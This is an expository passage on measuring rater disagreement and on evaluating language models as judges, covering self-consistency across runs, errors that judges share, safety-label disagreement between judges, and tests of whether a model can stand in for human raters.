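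Researchers also have to score the model differently. Suppose one model gives this comment a 70% chance of being called offensive and another gives it 100%. Both predictions match the majority label, so the two models are equally accurate. The average squared gap between the prediction and the ten individual labels, counted as 0 or 1, is 0.21 for the first model and 0.30 for the second. The first model does better on this measure because its prediction reflects the raters' disagreement. But the share of raters who call a comment offensive is only an estimate of the share among people in general. If the general share is 70%, the share among three random raters will typically miss it by 26 percentage points, and the share among ten by 14.

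*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025) describes a competition that scored teams on four datasets for predicting both the spread of labels for each item (its soft label) and the label that a particular annotator would give. Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, gave a language model examples of labels and asked it to predict individual annotators' choices. They report that this worked well and that combining the predictions also gave competitive soft labels.

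Another way to predict individual choices is to train a network with a separate output for each rater. The outputs share most of the network, so the model can use everyone's labels to learn what the items have in common and each person's labels to learn how that person differs. This requires many labels from each rater. In the study of German political speeches described earlier, each person rated only 20 passages, which is very few for learning that person's standards. The model also has no output for someone who wasn't in the training data.

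The gain from modelling individuals can be small. *The shape of individual differences in judgment* (2026) used data from 1,682 people who had each arranged 20 faces on a screen. A model of each person's impressions predicted how far apart that person would place two faces with an average rank correlation of 0.338, compared with 0.295 for a single model of everyone. The improvement is statistically clear, but the single model already achieved most of the accuracy. More complex versions of the individual model did no better.

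Reward models usually don't account for differences between people. A standard reward model gives each answer one score and turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a person will prefer the first answer. Zhang and colleagues trained such models and found that they favoured one answer about as strongly when annotators were divided as when they agreed. Training on every annotator's label instead of the majority label made the models favour answers less strongly overall, but didn't solve the problem.

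Even a perfect version of the standard model would give the same 50% to two answers that everyone finds equally good and to two answers that split people into opposing camps. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained models that predict a range of scores for each answer. These models scored 0.16 higher than the standard model at telling divisive pairs from pairs on which people agreed, on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A developer could use such predictions to find requests where the chatbot should ask what the user wants.

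Soft labels can also make errors look like opinions. If everyone thinks a comment is offensive but clicks the wrong button 20% of the time, its soft label will be 0.8. It will also be 0.8 if no one slips and a fifth of people sincerely disagree. Predicting individual raters' labels can separate the two cases, because slips are unpredictable while a sincere dissenter tends to dissent again on similar comments. If knowing who the rater is doesn't improve predictions, there is little reason to treat that rater's unusual labels as a point of view.

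Researchers can only do this if the dataset records who gave each label. Jha wanted to compare groups of annotators in four preference datasets but could use only two. Of the other two, one had a single rater for each conversation, and the standard release of the second contained averages without the annotators' identities.

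## Language models as raters

Language models now do much of the rating that people used to do, from labelling training data to scoring other models' answers. Researchers call a model in this role a judge and measure its reliability with alpha, the ICC and Pearson's r, as they do for human raters. They can compute these coefficients from any table of scores, but not all of the coefficients' assumptions suit models equally well.

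Repeating a rating works better with a model than with a person. A person may remember the score they gave last week, but a model normally starts each run without access to its earlier scores. Repeating a model's rating also costs almost nothing.

Language models used as judges are harder to treat as a random sample than human raters. An ICC computed from five teachers' ratings can generalise to other teachers, but five models chosen for their price or availability don't represent any clear population.

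The most doubtful assumption is that errors are independent. Developers train different models on much of the same text, and often on preferences from similar annotators, so several models may make the same mistake when rating the same item.

### One judge, several runs

A language model calculates a probability for each possible next word and usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. A model acting as a judge can therefore give the same answer a 4 on one run and a 5 on the next, which is a form of momentary error. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), each judge scored each response ten times, and at least one score in five differed from the judge's most frequent score for that response.

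Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, ran three open-weight models as judges, three times each with the same prompt and settings. On SummaC, the models classified summaries as consistent or inconsistent with their source articles. On MT-Bench, they chose which of two chatbots did better in a conversation, or marked a tie. Accuracy in the table is the average of the accuracies on consistent and inconsistent summaries.

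| Judge | Alpha with itself, SummaC | Alpha with itself, MT-Bench | SummaC accuracy, one run | Majority of three runs | No random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 0.63 | 0.51 | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen 3 | 0.79 | 0.56 | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

Even Qwen 3 gave the same verdict on all three runs for only 61% of the MT-Bench conversations. For the last column, Haldar and Hockenmaier made the models always pick the most likely word. This guarantees that a judge agrees with itself, but it didn't make the judges more accurate. They conclude that it made the judges less accurate, though the drops are no larger than the usual variation between runs.

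A judge can also be consistent without agreeing well with people. In *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge*, Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada (2025) had two models score each answer five times on a scale from 1 to 5. The full prompt described what each score meant and included a reference answer that deserved a 5. The table shows how the results changed when they removed these parts. The correlations use the average of the five runs.

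| Prompt | GPT-4o: alpha with itself | GPT-4o: correlation with people | Llama 3.1: alpha with itself | Llama 3.1: correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.91 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.64 |
| No score descriptions | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.56 |
| No reference answer | 0.92 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.58 |
| Neither | 0.90 | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.35 |

With both parts removed, GPT-4o's ratings were almost as self-consistent as before, but their correlation with human ratings fell by about a quarter. Checking only self-consistency would not have revealed this drop. Describing only the lowest and highest scores worked at least as well as describing all five.

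Averaging five runs raised the correlation with human scores above that of one run without random sampling, from 0.635 to 0.666 for GPT-4o and from 0.593 to 0.641 for Llama 3.1. The Spearman-Brown formula predicts almost the same gains. For GPT-4o, it gives the five-run average a reliability of 0.98, compared with 0.91 for one run, and correlations grow with the square root of reliability. By the same reasoning, averaging any number of further runs would add less than 0.02 to either model's correlation. The remaining gap to a perfect correlation comes from errors in the human scores and stable differences between the judge and people, which more runs won't reduce.

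### Several judges, one mistake

Adding different judges reduces the errors that are specific to each one, but it doesn't reduce an error that they share. Suppose every judge gives long answers extra points whatever their quality. As with human raters, this shared error becomes part of the measured item effect:

measured item effect = true quality + shared error

The table assumes a variance of 1 for true quality and for each judge's own errors. In the last column, the judges also share an error with a variance of 1.

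| | No shared error | Shared error |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability of one judge | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Reliability of five judges' average | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| Correlation of that average with true quality | 0.91 | 0.67 |
| The same correlation with unlimited judges | 1 | 0.71 |

The shared error makes the judges look more reliable while making their scores much less accurate. Alpha would rise too, for the same reason.

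Human ratings can reveal the judges' shared error if people don't make the same mistake. We can correlate the judges' average rating with a human panel's average and apply Spearman's correction for the unreliability of both. In the example, the corrected correlation is 0.71 and its square is about 0.5, so quality accounts for only half of the variance that the judges share.

*Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines how well 49 models give emotional support to a simulated user, including whether they withhold advice when they should. The researchers doubted that human ratings could provide a standard, so they relied on agreement between judges. Judges from five model families scored a sample of 297 cases, and their ordinal alpha was 0.91.

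The 0.91 is probably the reliability of the five judges' average rather than of a single judge. Huang and colleagues report correlations of only 0.47–0.63 for individual judges. If the judges correlate with each other at that level, the Spearman-Brown formula gives a reliability of 0.82–0.89 for an average of five. "Ordinal alpha" can also mean a version of Cronbach's alpha, which is closely related to ICC(3,k).

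Scores from repeated runs of one judge varied far less than scores from different judges (0.095 compared with 1.439, on scales from 1 to 10). Huang and colleagues therefore recommend combining different judges instead of rerunning one. This is good advice for reducing errors that differ between judges, but agreement among the five judges can't show whether they share an error.

On a separate set of conversations between people, the judges' scores correlated at about 0.40 with the supporters' self-ratings. Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that handles ties better, was only 0.15. Most supporters rated themselves near the top of the scale, and nobody used the judges' rubric, so these low values don't prove that the judges share a mistake.

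Huang and colleagues argue that human raters can't serve as the standard because their ratings correlate at only about 0.45. If that is the correlation between two individual raters, the average of five would have a reliability of 0.80. A human panel using the same rubric would therefore be a practical check, although its average would reflect the views of whoever took part.

Judges can also disagree strongly. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) had six judges answer yes/no questions about responses written by GPT-4o mini. The English requests included 300 that sought advice or automated decisions in fields such as finance, and 56 that concerned violence and other obvious harms. The table gives alpha between judges, with raw agreement in brackets.

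| Question about the response | Regulated advice | Violence and similar |
|---|---|---|
| Does it refuse? | 0.40 (99.8%) | 0.90 (95.5%) |
| Does it explain its decision? | 0.54 (77.1%) | 0.52 (77.2%) |
| Is it helpful? | 0.19 (90.1%) | 0.78 (90.2%) |
| Does it give warnings? | 0.13 (82.2%) | 0.52 (80.6%) |
| Is it culturally sensitive? | 0.19 (85.4%) | 0.03 (53.8%) |
| Is it safe? | −0.04 (73.8%) | 0.60 (92.0%) |

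Some of the alphas are low because the label is rare. Refusals to give advice, for example, almost never happened. On safety, though, a single judge with a different standard could explain most of the disagreement. Claude Haiku 4.5 called most of the advice unsafe on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give it. If one judge called 79% of the responses unsafe and the other five called none unsafe, pairs of judges would agree 74% of the time, as they did here, and alpha would be −0.15.

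A majority vote would remove that judge's standard from the labels without showing that the standard was wrong. GPT-4o mini, also one of the judges, gave all of its own advice the same safety verdict in all six languages tested. It was perfectly consistent, but a judge that never changes its verdict can't distinguish safe advice from unsafe advice.

### Can a model replace a human rater?

A common check is whether a model agrees with people as much as people agree with each other. This check is too easy to pass when people disagree about many of the items. *Beyond correlation* (2024) is about how human uncertainty affects such comparisons.

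Suppose people always agree on clear yes/no items and answer contested ones at random. A language model judge gets 20% of the clear items wrong and also answers the contested ones at random. If half the items are contested, two people agree 75% of the time and the judge agrees with a person 65% of the time. If 90% are contested, two people agree 55% of the time and the judge agrees with a person 53% of the time. The judge still gets 20% of the clear items wrong, but it now agrees with people almost as often as they agree with each other. Researchers can avoid this problem by reporting results separately for items on which people agree.

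The comparison also has to treat people and models alike. On MT-Bench, Haldar and Hockenmaier report that people matched the human majority 83% of the time and Qwen 3 did so 72% of the time. Each person's own vote probably counted towards that majority, which would favour the people. Alpha doesn't involve a majority, and the gap was smaller by that measure, with an alpha of 0.48 between people and 0.43 between people and Qwen 3.

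Another way to test a model is to add it to the human raters and see whether alpha falls. With k people and one model, only 2/(k + 1) of the pairs of raters include the model, so even a useless model barely changes alpha when k is large.

Adding several judges at once can hide the problem completely. Suppose alpha is 0.30 between people, 0.90 between judges and 0.20 between a person and a judge. If everyone uses the scale similarly, a pool of five people and five judges has an alpha of about:

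(10 × 0.30 + 25 × 0.20 + 10 × 0.90) / 45 = 0.38

Alpha rises from 0.30 to 0.38, although the judges agree with people less than people agree with each other.

*Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (He, Leng and colleagues, 2025) instead replaces one person at a time with the model. The model passes if alpha neither rises nor falls by more than a margin based on the difference in alpha between two groups of people. The table shows the results for GPT-4o mini, with 19 people rating films and 43 rating the truthfulness of political statements.

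| | People only | One replaced by model | One replaced by random labels | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films | 0.199 | 0.199 | 0.164 | 0.025 |
| Statements | 0.098 | 0.100 | 0.090 | 0.034 |

The model passed the test, which requires p below 0.05, for films (p = 0.004) but not for statements (p = 0.155). Random labels came closer to passing for statements (p = 0.092). In a pool of 43 people, each person belongs to fewer than 5% of the pairs, so replacing one person's ratings with random labels has little effect on alpha. The test therefore needs a small pool of people who agree reasonably well, and it could pass a bad judge if the pool is large and alpha is low. It can also fail a good judge, because a model that predicts people's shared view better than an individual does will raise alpha.

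**The alternative annotator test.** In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) leave out each person in turn and check, item by item, whether the model's rating or that person's is closer to the remaining people's ratings. The closer one wins the item, and a tie counts as a win for both. The model beats the person if its share of wins plus an allowance is significantly higher than the person's share. It passes the test if it beats at least half the people. The allowance is 10 percentage points for crowd workers and 20 for experts, whose time costs more.

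The test needs at least three people and 50–100 items. On nine of ten datasets, at least one of six models passed with some version of the prompt. Results also differed between attributes of the same items. On images of skin lesions, the models passed for colour but had difficulty with aspects of shape such as asymmetry.

The test assumes the remaining people are a good standard, so the ideal judge gives their majority or average answer. Calderon and colleagues warn that a model may pass because the people are careless or unqualified, and ask researchers to report human agreement alongside the result.

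A bad judge can also pass against excellent raters if one label is rare. Suppose 5 of 100 answers are dangerous and three experts identify all five. A judge that calls every answer safe ties with each expert on 95 answers and loses on five. The judge therefore ties or wins on 95% of answers and each expert on 100%, so with an allowance of 20 points the judge passes easily, despite missing every dangerous answer. In such cases, researchers should use the modified test that Calderon and colleagues offer for imbalanced labels.

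Scores that cluster at one end of a scale may cause similar problems. On a set of summaries, Mistral's ratings correlated at only 0.12 with the experts' ratings, but Mistral had the highest average probability of doing at least as well as an expert, 0.62. GPT-4o had a correlation of 0.54 and a probability of 0.48. Calderon and colleagues attribute this mismatch partly to imbalance in the scores.

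**Replacing one rating per item.** Replacing one of the three experts with the judge that calls everything safe would reduce alpha from 1 to 0.48, so the judge would fail a test based on alpha in a small panel. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) develops a test of this kind that also works when different people rate different items. The test takes three human ratings for each item, replaces one with the model's, and compares alpha before and after. This is repeated with resampled items, and the model passes if disagreement (1 − alpha) rises by less than 10% in at least 95% of the samples.

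This test works only if people agree enough to provide a standard. A judge that answers at random belongs to two of the three pairs of ratings on each item, so it cuts alpha to about a third of its human value. The test permits a loss of 0.1 × (1 − alpha), so a random judge, which loses about two thirds of alpha, can pass if human alpha is below about 0.13. In simulations, Omar and colleagues found that random judges began to pass when human alpha fell below 0.1, and they recommend a human alpha of at least 0.2.

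The researchers tested 18 models on 20 datasets. With a standard prompt, 71 of 201 model-dataset combinations passed, and 95 passed with the best prompt for each. One set of images had known correct labels. On these images, eight of the nine model-prompt combinations that were at least as accurate as the average person passed, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

A model can pass when tested against the whole pool of raters and still represent some groups of them poorly. Four models passed on the DICES safety ratings, but only one also passed within each of 13 demographic groups. The other three failed among Latinx raters.

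Omar and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't detect errors that the model shares with people. The same is true of the other tests, since they all use human ratings as the standard. If people and the model both favour long answers, that shared preference will help the model pass.

**Items with more than one defensible rating.** These tests use one answer from each person, even when that person considers several answers reasonable. Suppose "rude" and "not rude" are both defensible for 40% of emails, and people forced to choose always pick "rude" for these. Judge A labels every clear email correctly but labels the ambiguous ones "not rude", so it agrees with people 60% of the time. Judge B gets a fifth of the clear emails wrong but labels the ambiguous ones "rude", so it agrees with people 88% of the time and would be the choice of a researcher who looked only at agreement.

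*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) proposes asking raters to select every answer they consider reasonable. Researchers can then compare model judges with human raters on the decisions the ratings will support, such as blocking a comment if at least half of people could reasonably call it toxic. In an experiment with five commercial models and online comments, the judge selected by the usual methods performed 34% worse than the one selected by this approach.

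The analysis assumes that all raters make slips at the same rate and choose between reasonable answers in the same way. Both assumptions could fail if, for instance, one group of raters says "toxic" whenever it is in doubt and another never does. The method could also pass a bad judge if careless raters select both answers to clear questions, because those questions would then look ambiguous and the judge's mistakes on them could count as reasonable answers.
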